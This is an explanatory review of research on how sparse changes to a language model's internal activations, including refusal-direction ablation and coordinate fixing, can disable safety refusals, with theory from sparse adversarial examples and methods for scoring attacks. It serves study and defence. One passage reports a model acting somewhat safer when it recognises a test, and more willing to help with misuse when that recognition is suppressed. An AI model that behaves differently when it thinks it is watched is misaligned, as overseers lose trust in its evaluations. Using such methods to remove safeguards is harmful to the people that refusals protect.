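# How fragile safety training is to sparse perturbations of a model's internal activations

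## What is changed inside the model, and who could change it?

Engineers use safety training to teach a language model to decline harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb, while still answering harmless ones, such as how to bake bread. To produce either reply, the model turns the text into long lists of numbers, transforms them step by step, and ends by choosing the next word. Researchers call the intermediate numbers activations, and anyone who can alter them while the model runs can alter the reply. Such an alteration is called a perturbation, and it is sparse if it changes only a few of the numbers. How few changes are enough to make refusals fail bears on both the model's security and what safety training did to the model.

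### From a request to the next word

Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of similar layers. In gpt-oss-20b, for example, a tokenizer first splits a request into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 201,088. The model then looks up a vector of 2,880 numbers for each token and passes these vectors through 24 layers. These sizes are from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

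Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings information from earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. The feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector; each computes an output and adds it on:

x(l+1) = x(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here x(l) is a token's vector on entering layer l, a(l) is the attention output and m(l) is the MLP output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers affect one another only through what they add to it. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so a change at one layer carries forward to all later layers.

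After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It uses these scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and runs again. The model writes a refusal the same way, one token at a time, typically starting with some form of "I'm sorry".

Studies of fragility count two different things, coordinates and MLP neurons, which are easy to mix up. A coordinate is one entry of an activation vector, such as one of the 2,880 numbers above. An MLP neuron is one entry of a longer, temporary vector inside the feed-forward block, which expands its input, applies a non-linear function and then projects the result back down to the width of the stream. *AISA* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, 4,096 coordinates in its stream and 14,336 neurons in each layer. That makes roughly 459,000 neurons in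 all. Ten coordinates are therefore about a quarter of a percent of the stream at one point, while ten neurons are about two thousandths of a percent of the model's neurons. Neurons are harder to count in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of gpt-oss-20b, for example, holds 32 alternative feed-forward blocks and uses only four of them for any one token.

Using a single stream is a design choice. *mHC* (2025) describes a way to stably train models with several parallel streams that mix from layer to layer. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most tools for studying a model's internals assume one stream and do not directly apply to models with several. A count of coordinates from a single-stream model also has no obvious equivalent in a multi-stream model.

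### What safety training acts on

After its first stage of training, a model can continue text but does not reliably refuse harmful requests. Developers then train it to refuse, mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model harmful requests paired with refusals and adjust its weights, the stored numbers that determine every layer's computation, until it is likely to refuse. In preference optimisation, they take pairs of answers to the same request and train the model towards the answer preferred by people, or by a model standing in for them. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models with deliberative alignment, a further variant that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

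For supervised fine-tuning the quantity to minimise is the negative log-likelihood of the desired answer y given the request x:

L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token. Only the probabilities of text enter this formula. Suppose one model refuses because a hundred redundant internal signals all point the same way, and another because of a single signal that barely clears its threshold. If the two give the same probabilities to the same refusals, their loss is identical, and nothing in the formula favours the sturdier arrangement. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, propose this as the reason why small internal disturbances can undo refusals: training adjusts the outputs without making the states behind them stable. They offer it as a hypothesis. Their experiments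 show that disturbances make the original safe answers less probable, which fits the explanation but does not rule out others.

The usual tests also measure only how an intact model responds to text. To check gpt-oss, OpenAI had grading models judge whether answers to disallowed requests broke its policies. Both sizes of the model scored a perfect 1.000 on the standard test for violent illicit requests. On a harder set of multi-turn conversations, the larger model scored 0.817 and the smaller 0.744. Two models could get the same scores even if one's refusals survived much larger internal disturbances than the other's.

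Safety training may also lack depth in an older sense. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that it mainly changes the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens, so a model that does not start with a refusal tends to keep answering. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) attributes this pattern to the human habit of putting a refusal first, training penalties that keep the model close to its original behaviour, and the strong influence of early tokens on later ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats the pattern as established for current models. However, depth along the answer is separate from stability of the activations, because a model could return to refusing halfway through an answer and still depend on the same few internal numbers each time.

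### Adding, removing and fixing

Here h is the activation vector of one token at one layer, and h′ is the same vector after someone has changed it. Most of the experiments on refusal use one of three operations.

*Adding a vector*, or steering, shifts the activation by a set amount:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v gives the direction of the push and the number α its strength. The push is the same whatever the request was.

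*Removing a component*, or directional ablation, deletes the part of the activation that lies along a direction r:

h′ = h − ((h · r) / ‖r‖²) r

The fraction measures how much of h points along r, and the formula subtracts that much. An activation with no component along r is unchanged. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) use this operation in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, with r set to the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. Some people make the removal permanent by editing the model's weights, which is called abliteration.

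*Fixing a coordinate* overwrites chosen entries and leaves the others alone:

h′ᵢ = c for every i in a chosen set S, and h′ᵢ = hᵢ for every other i

The constant c might be zero or the average value of that entry. The same formula applies to neurons if h is the hidden vector of a feed-forward block.

These operations can differ in how many of a vector's entries they change. For example, fixing the first entry of h = (3, 1, 2, 0) at zero gives (0, 1, 2, 0), which changes one number. Removing the component of h along r = (½, ½, ½, ½) changes all four numbers, even though it removes only one direction. The dot product h · r is 3, so the formula subtracts 1.5 from every entry and leaves (1.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1.5).

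Fixing a coordinate is a sparse change, because it touches few coordinates. Directional ablation is a low-rank change, because it touches few directions. If the changes that an intervention makes across thousands of requests are stacked in a matrix, one per row, the rank is the number of independent directions among the rows. Directional ablation produces rows that are all multiples of r, so the matrix has rank one, but every column is full unless r contains zeros. Fixing k coordinates fills at most k columns and can have any rank up to k. The two interventions are the same only when a single coordinate is set to zero, which removes the component along that coordinate's axis. Otherwise, we can infer little about how many coordinates control refusal from the finding that one direction controls it. In the four open models that Siu and colleagues tested, keeping most of the effect of directional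 ablation took about half of the stream's coordinates.

A feed-forward block writes to the residual stream through a matrix, so altering one neuron adds a multiple of one column of that matrix to the stream. This rank-one change is as sparse as possible when measured by the number of neurons altered, but it is usually dense in the stream's coordinates.

Sparsity also depends on the choice of axes, whereas rank does not. Elhage and colleagues argued that the residual stream has no privileged basis, meaning no coordinate system whose individual axes carry special meaning. Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that connects to it, leaves the model's behavior unchanged, but a vector that had one non-zero entry may then have thousands. If this argument held without exception for trained models, the number of residual-stream coordinates a perturbation changes would be almost arbitrary. Counting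 MLP neurons is more meaningful, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change the result. Training may still give the stream's own axes some meaning, but that has to be tested by experiment.

### Who can reach the activations

All three operations require white-box access, the ability to read and change a model's weights and activations. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access and can run the model on their own hardware, stop the computation at any layer, and avoid a provider's filters. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it acknowledged that it could neither add safeguards later nor revoke access, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) assumes that adversaries could disable some of the model's refusals. As a test, OpenAI disabled refusals itself through extra training that rewarded compliance with unsafe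 requests. It concluded that even with additional training in biology and hacking, gpt-oss-120b stayed below OpenAI's "High" capability threshold in both areas. Removing refusals exposes the abilities a model has, so the harm depends on how capable the model is.

Researchers use "tampering" to mean any change to a model's weights or activations that weakens its safeguards. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) count tampering as successful only if the model complies with more unsafe requests and keeps most of its general ability. In their main comparison, they allowed a drop of at most 10 percent on a test of knowledge and reasoning. The second condition matters because a badly damaged model may stop refusing simply by no longer making sense.

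In the same comparison, the most severe attack was typically a form of fine-tuning, which changes many of the model's weights. An attacker who has the weights therefore doesn't need to keep the change small. The smallest number of coordinates that breaks refusals is better read as a measure of the model's fragility than as a prediction of what an attacker will do.

Users of a hosted model, such as a commercial chatbot, normally can't change its activations directly, because they only send and receive text while the activations stay on the provider's machines. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through an interface, which changes its weights but doesn't let customers control a chosen activation. Someone who steals the weights has the same access as the holder of an open model.

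Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, named two exceptions. Some retrieval systems, which look up documents to help a model answer, encode the documents and insert them directly as activations instead of tokens, so whoever controls the retrieval controls part of the model's internal state. Models that accept images likewise place the encoded image among the activations of the text. In models of 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, Fort found that someone who controlled a few activations near the input could dictate long stretches of output. The target outputs were strings of random tokens, so the experiments did not test refusals. This route also gives less control than full white-box access. A person who uploads a picture can change activations only indirectly, through the image encoder, and only near the input, so they cannot single out a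 coordinate in a middle layer. Retrieval systems that insert documents as ordinary text do not provide this route.

### Why the question reaches hosted models

A developer can change a model's activations even when no outsider can, and has good reason to do so. Testing a model with prompts gives only a lower bound on its worst behaviour, because there are far more possible prompts than anyone could try. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether tampering could help fill this gap. They took 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from which various methods had supposedly removed hazardous biological knowledge, and tried to recover that knowledge with five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks. Models that were vulnerable to fine-tuning or disturbed activations also tended to be vulnerable to prompts, and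 fine-tuning usually recovered more knowledge than the best prompt attack. A developer could therefore use tampering to make a cautious estimate of what prompt attacks that nobody has invented yet could achieve. Che and colleagues also tested refusals directly by using the same kinds of attack on nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply, and scoring how far each complied. However, all this evidence comes from variants of one model, and the disturbances to activations were not designed to be sparse.

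Anthropic, which offers its most capable models only as hosted services, already changes activations as part of its testing. With Claude Opus 4.6, it suppressed the internal representations associated with recognising a test. According to the results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, which suggests that ordinary tests had made it look somewhat safer than it was. Anthropic also allowed that the model may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case the suppression removed part of the safeguard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes the same kind of test.

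## What does research on sparse adversarial examples predict?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong, such as a photograph of a cat that a classifier labels as guacamole after changes no human would notice. Researchers counted how many pixels must change to alter an image's label long before anyone counted the activations behind a refusal. Adversarial examples change the input rather than the activations directly, but a later layer receives a vector of activations much as the first layer receives an image. Results about images therefore suggest what to expect at first for refusals, if their assumptions also hold inside a language model.

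### Three measures of a change

Let δ be the perturbation, meaning the altered vector minus the original. Three measures of its size are common:

‖δ‖₀ = the number of entries of δ that are not zero

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … )

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

The ℓ0 size is the number of entries changed, the ℓ2 size is ordinary straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single entry. For example, δ = (3, 0, 4, 0) has an ℓ0 size of 2, an ℓ2 size of 5 and an ℓ∞ size of 4. Spreading the same ℓ2 size evenly over all four entries gives (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5), which raises the ℓ0 size to 4 and lowers the ℓ∞ size to 2.5.

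A budget is an upper limit on one of these measures. With an ℓ0 budget of k, an attacker can change any k entries by any amount, while with an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change every entry, but only slightly. An ℓ0 budget also depends on whether k counts pixels or coordinates, because a colour pixel consists of three numbers and changing one pixel can mean changing three coordinates.

### Searching for the smallest count

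One of the early sparse methods was the saliency-map attack, from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015). It uses the network's derivatives to estimate which input values most strongly push the output towards a wrong label, and changes those. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) searched for a single pixel they could alter to change the label, using only the label probabilities that the network returned. They succeeded on 68.36 percent of test images from the Kaggle version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and on 16.04 percent of images from the larger ImageNet. The well-known CIFAR-10 figure depends on the test set. According to *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023), the same attack succeeded on only 23 to 35 percent of images from the original CIFAR-10, depending on the network.

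Even a single changed pixel can be easy to see if an attack limits only the number of pixels it changes, and not how much each one changes. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2019) therefore also limited the change to each pixel, with tighter limits in smooth areas such as sky. In their example image, the attack without this limit changed 0.04 percent of the pixels, all clearly visible. The attack with the limit was invisible but changed 2.7 percent, nearly 70 times as many.

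Finding the true minimum is hard for two reasons. There are about 3.6 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 10 coordinates out of 4,096, far too many to try. The usual shortcut, following a slope downhill, also fails, because a count has no slope. Shrinking an entry from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves the count unchanged, and the count drops only when the entry reaches exactly zero. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count with a smooth formula:

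ℓ̂₀(δ) = Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

With σ = 0.001, an entry of 1 contributes 0.999, almost a full count, and an entry of 0.1 contributes 0.91. The contribution changes gradually between these values, which gives the search a slope to follow. But an entry of 0.001 contributes only 0.001, even though it is still a changed coordinate, so a search can end with hundreds of tiny changes that add very little to the total. To remove them, Cinà and colleagues set entries below a threshold to zero at every step, and raise or lower the threshold depending on whether the attack currently works. In tests on 18 image models, σ-zero found smaller perturbations than the competing attacks.

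Any count that such a search returns is an upper bound, because someone may later find a smaller set. A weak search therefore makes a network look more robust than it is.

### Why a count needs a limit on magnitude

A small calculation shows how the measures can disagree about the same model. Suppose the layers after some point read refusal from an activation vector h through a linear score:

s = w · h − t

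The model refuses as long as the score s is above zero. The vector has 4,096 coordinates, and the weight vector w has length 1. For one harmful request, s is 6, so an attacker must lower it by 6. The attacker can change each coordinate by at most 4.

Moving coordinate i by 4 lowers the score by at most 4|wᵢ|. The attacker does best by choosing the coordinates with the largest weights, and the smallest sufficient count is the smallest k for which

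4 × (the sum of the k largest |wᵢ|) ≥ 6

If all 4,096 weights are equal, each is 1/64, because 4,096 × (1/64)² = 1. Changing one coordinate then lowers the score by 1/16, and 96 coordinates must change. Now suppose that 16 weights are 0.2 and the other 4,080 are about 0.009 each, which keeps the length at 1. Changing one of the 16 coordinates with large weights can lower the score by 0.8. Eight of them must change, for a total of 6.4, because seven lower the score by only 5.6.

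The smallest ℓ2 perturbation has length 6 in both cases, because the most efficient perturbation points directly opposite to w and lowers the score by 1 per unit of length, however w's weight is distributed among the coordinates. The ℓ∞ measure reverses the ranking. If every coordinate may change, the equal-weight score requires a change of 0.094 in each, compared with 0.14 for the concentrated score.

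| What it takes to lower the score by 6 | Equal weights | 16 large weights |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, each moving by at most 4 | 96 | 8 |
| Coordinates, with no limit on movement | 1 | 1 |
| Size of that single change, at the largest weight | 384 | 30 |
| Smallest ℓ2 perturbation | 6 | 6 |
| Smallest ℓ∞ perturbation | 0.094 | 0.14 |

Without the cap, changing one coordinate with a non-zero weight is always enough, because a large enough change makes up for a small weight. The number of changed coordinates is therefore informative only together with a limit on the size of the changes, and that limit has to relate to the values the coordinates normally take.

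Real networks behave the same way. Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (*Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, 2022) attacked a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images. The median attack had to alter 13 pixels when their values were kept within the normal range, but only one when they could go to 100 times that range. For an existing defence that recognises a digit by trying to reconstruct it, the same change lowered the median from 22 pixels to one.

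Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, argue that deep networks in general should be this fragile when values are unlimited. They consider networks built from ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones alone. Such a network is linear within each of a huge number of regions. If it has m output scores, changing any m input coordinates is normally just enough to move all m scores in a chosen direction. When the input crosses into the next region, the linear formula changes, and the attacker works out a new direction for the same m coordinates. The number of changed coordinates stays at m however many times the attacker does this. One extra coordinate helps the attacker avoid getting stuck at the borders between regions.

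The predicted number for MNIST, which has ten digits, is 11 pixels. Shamir and colleagues found 11 pixels that could turn a 7 into any other digit, and found no such set of 10. They did not prove that the procedure always reaches its target, since in principle its steps could keep shrinking before it gets there. If the argument applied to a model that only chose between refusing and complying, changing about three coordinates would be enough to switch its choice, whatever its safety training.

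Shamir and colleagues also conclude that adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, should not remove sparse adversarial examples. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that attacks on adversarially trained image models generally have to change more coordinates. These findings are compatible, because training may well increase the number of coordinates an attack must change when pixel values stay within their normal range, but still leave the network vulnerable to attacks that set a few coordinates to enormous values.

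A successful sparse attack does not show that the network's decision depends on the few coordinates it changed. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) studied attacks that limit the sum of all absolute changes (the ℓ1 measure), which tend to put large changes on few coordinates. They then capped the change to each coordinate and reran the attacks. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, the capped attacks kept a median of 97 percent of their success, while the largest change fell by a median of 80 percent and the perturbations spread over nearly three times as many coordinates. The original attacks had found one sparse solution among many, most of them less sparse. Clipping the finished perturbations worked far worse than rerunning the attacks, by up to 88 percentage points, because clipped changes are not made up for by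 changes to other coordinates.

### Must sparse adversarial examples exist?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a result that does keep every coordinate within limits. Their inputs are lists of n numbers between 0 and 1, so each input is a point in an n-dimensional cube. A classifier divides the cube into regions, one for each label. Take a class whose region fills at most half of the cube, and let U be the highest density that inputs of this class reach anywhere. U is 1 if they spread evenly over the whole cube, and larger if they cluster. For a random input from the class, the probability is at least

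1 − 2U exp(−k²/n)

that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that changing at most k numbers will make it wrong.

The proof uses the fact that, in a high-dimensional cube, almost every point is close to any region that fills at least half of the cube. The region outside the class is that large, so the points that k changes cannot move into it make up at most 2 exp(−k²/n) of the cube. An input is safe only if it is one of these points, and the probability of that is at most their share of the cube multiplied by U. The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the regions, so the theorem covers any classifier, however it was trained.

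With 4,096 coordinates and evenly spread inputs, changing 111 coordinates (2.7 percent) is enough for at least 90 percent of the class. But the guarantee weakens quickly if the inputs cluster. If the class fills only half of the range along each axis, U is 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, and the formula gives no guarantee until an attacker can change 3,411 coordinates (83 percent). If the class fills less than about 37 percent of each range, there is no guarantee even if the attacker can change every coordinate.

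Shafahi and colleagues discuss this escape and argue that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. They compared CIFAR-10 images with MNIST digits enlarged to almost the same size (3,072 and 3,136 numbers per image, respectively). The CIFAR-10 classifier was far easier to fool, measured by ℓ2. Other escapes are possible if the classifier may answer "don't know", or if adversarial examples exist but are too hard to compute.

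The half-the-cube condition complicates applying the theorem to refusals. If a model either refuses or complies, at least one of the two regions fills half the space or less, but it could be either one. The theorem might therefore show only that someone can push harmless requests into refusal.

### Discarding the extremes

The single-coordinate attack on a linear score works because one enormous term can outweigh thousands of honest ones. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, studied how to prevent this in a case simple enough for exact analysis. Each input has a hidden label, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and its d coordinates are noisy hints about the label:

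x = yμ + noise

Here y is the label, μ holds the strength of each hint, and the noise follows a bell curve. With no attacker, the best classifier is linear, meaning it takes the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates. But every linear classifier fails if an attacker can change one coordinate by any amount.

The remedy is truncation, in which the classifier computes the same products, sorts them, discards the k largest and the k smallest, and adds up the rest. Suppose the products are 2, 1, 1, 1 and −1, with a sum of 4, and an attacker changes the 2 to −100. The ordinary sum falls to −98, which flips the label. With k = 1, the classifier discards the −100 and one 1, and the rest add up to +1, so the label stays the same.

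When an attacker can change up to k coordinates, the classifier discards any changed product that is more extreme than all the original ones. A changed product that survives must lie within the original range, where it can do only limited damage. Delgosha and colleagues prove that truncation and attack together can move the score by at most 8k times the largest original product, no matter how large the attacker's changes are.

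If all d hints are equally strong, the largest budget any defence can withstand is about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. This limit is sharp: as d grows, a truncated classifier facing a budget below it does as well as if there were no attacker, and above it no classifier does better than chance. The limit is near √d because each hint is weak, with a strength of about 1/√d, so a coordinate looks nearly the same under either label. The attacker has to overwrite it only in the small share of cases that would reveal the label. This share is also proportional to 1/√d, so over d coordinates the attacker needs a multiple of √d changes.

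For 4,096 coordinates, √d is 64, and this attack changes about 51 coordinates on average. At this size, the constants in the defender's guarantee are so large that it doesn't cover even one change. The √d figure therefore describes how the threshold grows with the length of the vector, but a real model can't be assumed to withstand 64 changes.

The results differ when some coordinates give stronger hints than others. In one example, a single coordinate has a strength of d^(−1/3) and the others have about d^(−1/2), so with 4,096 coordinates it is about four times as strong as each of the rest. A classifier that uses this coordinate withstands budgets up to roughly d^(1/3), or 16 at this size, while one that ignores it withstands roughly d^(1/2), or 64. The defender does better without the most informative coordinate because it is also the most rewarding to attack. In another example, where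 the strength falls off gradually from one block of coordinates to the next, there is no threshold, and the error rises steadily with the budget. The defender must then give up some accuracy to gain robustness.

Later work relaxed parts of this setting. *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2022) found the same √d threshold for many other kinds of noise, if the noise is independent across coordinates and every hint has equal strength. *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2024) showed that a defender need not know the distribution in advance, because with enough examples, ideal adversarial training finds weights that do nearly as well as the best truncated linear classifier.

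Beliaev and colleagues put truncation into the first layer of real networks and added adversarial training. When an attacker could change eight pixels of an MNIST image by almost any amount, accuracy was 59 percent with truncation and zero without it. For CIFAR-10-style photographs, where they applied truncation more loosely, accuracy was 53 percent with it and 26 percent without. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. These figures depend on how many attempts the attacker makes. On MNIST, the truncated network scored 86 percent after 300 attempts per image and 59 percent after 5,000, and a longer search might have lowered it further.

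### From pixels to activations

The arithmetic for a linear score applies directly wherever later layers compute refusal as an approximately linear function of the activations. The number of coordinates that must change, when the size of each change is capped, then depends on the margin, the cap and how unevenly the weights are distributed across coordinates. A refusal that is hard to overturn would therefore have a large margin and many small weights. As with adversarial examples, a search that finds a small set of coordinates shows that one sparse change works, but not whether refusal depends only on those coordinates.

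The theorems transfer less well. Pixels have a fixed range, but activation coordinates have no fixed minimum or maximum, and their normal ranges can differ greatly. Activations also cluster and vary together, which weakens the cube theorem and breaks the assumption of independent hints. The argument for about three coordinates has a further gap, because transformers are not purely piecewise linear. Most of them rescale a vector to a standard size before a layer processes it, so an enormous value in one coordinate shrinks all the others and may leave the model incoherent instead of compliant. All of these coordinate counts also mean little unless the activations have a privileged basis.

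The attacks also differ in how they apply perturbations. A pixel attack usually computes a new perturbation for each image and applies it once. Experiments on refusal often use one fixed change for every request, which makes the attack harder, but they apply it at every token and sometimes at every layer, which makes it easier. Changing eight coordinates at each of 32 layers while a model processes 200 tokens alters 51,200 numbers, so a budget of eight is hard to interpret unless a paper states where and how often the change is applied.

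A more basic problem with truncation is that anyone with white-box access to a language model can remove it or change the activations after it. This defence protects an image classifier because the attacker can change the image but not the network. Truncation could help a language model only where outsiders can influence some activations but not the computation, as with retrieval systems that insert documents directly as activations.

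The same limit applies to certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within a given budget can change a particular output. For sparse changes to images, the main technique is randomised ablation. The defender makes thousands of copies of an input and hides all but a few random coordinates in each. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the output. With 4,096 coordinates, 100 visible in each copy and eight altered, about 18 percent of the copies leave an altered coordinate visible. If the most common label leads the next by more than 36 percentage points, the attacker cannot change the output. This argument does not depend on the size of the changes. Beliaev and colleagues nevertheless say that the method loses its guarantees once pixels can leave their normal range, though they were unable to test it.

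Certificates for language models have so far focused on the input text. *CluCERT* (2025) adapts voting over randomised copies to prompts, and *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) derives certificates for rewordings that preserve a prompt's meaning. Neither covers sparse changes to activations, and such a certificate may not exist yet. Randomised ablation would be hard to apply to activations because the rest of the model would have to give a sensible answer from about 2 percent of a layer's coordinates at a time, which no standard language model learns to do.

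## How is the size of an internal change measured, and do random changes break refusals?

If someone reports that changing one coordinate makes a model stop refusing, they could have changed one number in the whole computation or several thousand. For example, suppose a model with 32 layers reads a harmful request of 40 tokens and writes an answer of 160 tokens. Each layer has a separate activation vector for each token, so the same coordinate appears 6,400 times.

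| Where "one coordinate" changes | Numbers changed |
|---|---|
| Last token of the request, one layer | 1 |
| Every token of the request, one layer | 40 |
| Every token of the request and the answer, one layer | 200 |
| Every token, every layer | 6,400 |

A full budget must therefore state how many coordinates change, by how much, at which layers and token positions, and whether the change is repeated for every token the model generates. Repetition matters because if the change is made only while the model processes the request, the model can start refusing again partway through its answer. Repeating the change at every generated token counteracts this throughout the answer.

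The effect of repeating a change across layers depends on the operation. Fixing a coordinate at zero in all 32 layers keeps it at zero. Adding 1 to it at every layer leaves it 32 higher by the end, unless the model's own layers cancel some of the increase. Random noise also accumulates, but more slowly, because independent draws partly cancel. If each of 32 layers adds noise a tenth as long as the activation, the total noise is about 57 percent as long as the activation (0.1 × √32).

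### Large compared with what?

There are two natural ways to compare a change with the activations the model normally produces:

relative length = ‖δ‖₂ / ‖h‖₂

relative shift of coordinate i = |δᵢ| / sᵢ

Here δ is the change, h is the original activation, and sᵢ is how much coordinate i usually varies from one text to another. A shift of 4 is extreme for a coordinate that usually varies by 0.5, and trivial for one that varies by 40.

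The two comparisons can give opposite impressions of a sparse change. If all 4,096 coordinates of a vector vary around zero by the same amount s, the vector is about 64s long. Moving one coordinate by 10s then changes the vector by only 16 percent of its length, but gives that coordinate a value it would almost never take on its own. A paper on sparse changes should therefore report the change relative to the coordinate's usual variation, though relative length can be enough for dense changes.

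The budget should also specify whether the attacker uses the same change for every request and how many attempts they get. An attacker who can try 30 changes and keep the best will look much stronger than one who gets a single try.

### When has a refusal failed?

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers, so measuring it requires a rule for what counts as an answer. The simplest method searches each response for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts everything else as a success. This can miss successes, because some models open with a disclaimer and then comply. It can also count gibberish from a damaged model as a success, because gibberish contains no refusal phrases. The usual alternative is a judge, a second language model that reads the request and the response and classifies the response as harmful or not.

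Different scoring methods can give very different attack success rates for a damaged model. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored responses with the classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests; with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta; and by matching refusal phrases. In one test they stored the weights and activations of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, with only four bits per number. This severely damaged the model. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 7.6 to 3,232, and its average score on 11 ability tests fell from 0.68 to 0.31. The attack success rate was 0 percent by the HarmBench classifier, 72 percent by Llama Guard and 100 percent by phrase matching.

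Only the first of these figures makes sense, because a model that writes incoherent text cannot help anyone do anything. If incoherent text counted as success, the smallest successful budget would measure how easily the model breaks down. The kind of ability test that Hossain and colleagues require is still needed when incoherent answers are excluded, because a disturbed model can write fluent sentences and still have lost much of its knowledge. The test has to run while the change is in place.

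Even on readable text, judges make mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels, on responses that four open models gave to prompt attacks. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance. However, people labelled only responses that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample was mostly missing the plain refusals that make up most of a normal test and that any judge gets right. The finding is best taken as a warning about false positives. The paper's remedy is to multiply a reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirm. With a precision of one half, a reported 60 percent becomes 30 percent.

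*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) had human raters label compliance, refusal and coherence separately. Llama Guard 3 agreed with them on compliance in 94.8 percent of 97 responses, and all five of its errors overstated the attack's success. The same judge found 72 percent compliance in a wrecked model, so its accuracy evidently depends on the kind of text it classifies.

A poor judge may distort comparisons between models less than it distorts the success rates themselves. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applied a keyword judge and a model judge to 38,947 responses from 79 models. The keyword judge reported more successes, but the two ranked the models similarly (rank correlation 0.87). Judges in *ShallowDefend* agreed only moderately about individual responses, so that paper reports its results under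 several judges.

### Fort's law for dictating output

In 2023 Fort tried to connect the size of an internal budget with the amount of output it controls:

t_max = κfa / n

The symbols mean the following:

- t_max is the longest string of output tokens that the attacker can dictate exactly, taken as the length at which half of the attempts succeed.
- a is the number of input tokens whose activations the attacker controls.
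- f is the fraction of each activation vector's coordinates that the attacker may change. Fort picked these coordinates at random.
- n is the number of different inputs on which the same perturbation has to work at once, each with its own target string.
- κ, the attack multiplier, is a constant measured separately for each model.

The idea behind the law is that each coordinate the attacker controls can determine a certain amount of output, so an attacker who controls twice as many should be able to dictate a string twice as long. If the same perturbation has to work on two inputs, it must determine two strings, so each can be only half as long.

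For Pythia-70M, the smallest of the five Pythia models that Fort tested, κ is about 24 and each activation vector has 512 coordinates. An attacker who controls 5 percent of one token's coordinates controls about 26 of them. With a = 1 and n = 1, the law gives 24.2 × 0.05 ≈ 1.2 output tokens, or roughly 21 coordinates for each output token the attacker dictates. Fort checked the role of f on a larger model with fractions such as an eighth, a quarter and a half, so this example extrapolates somewhat. The number of coordinates needed per output token hardly changed with model size, staying between 15 and 24 across the Pythia models, the largest of which has 2.8 billion parameters, although Microsoft's Phi-1 needed 48.

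The perturbation could control output far away from it. In the 70-million-parameter model, Fort found no loss of control when up to 100 unrelated tokens separated the two. With 2,000 tokens in between, changing one token's activations could still dictate about eight output tokens. Replacing input tokens with other tokens was far weaker, taking about eight replaced tokens to dictate one. Much of the difference arises because a token's activations can hold more information than the token itself. Per bit of input, the strengths of the two attacks were within a factor of two of each other.

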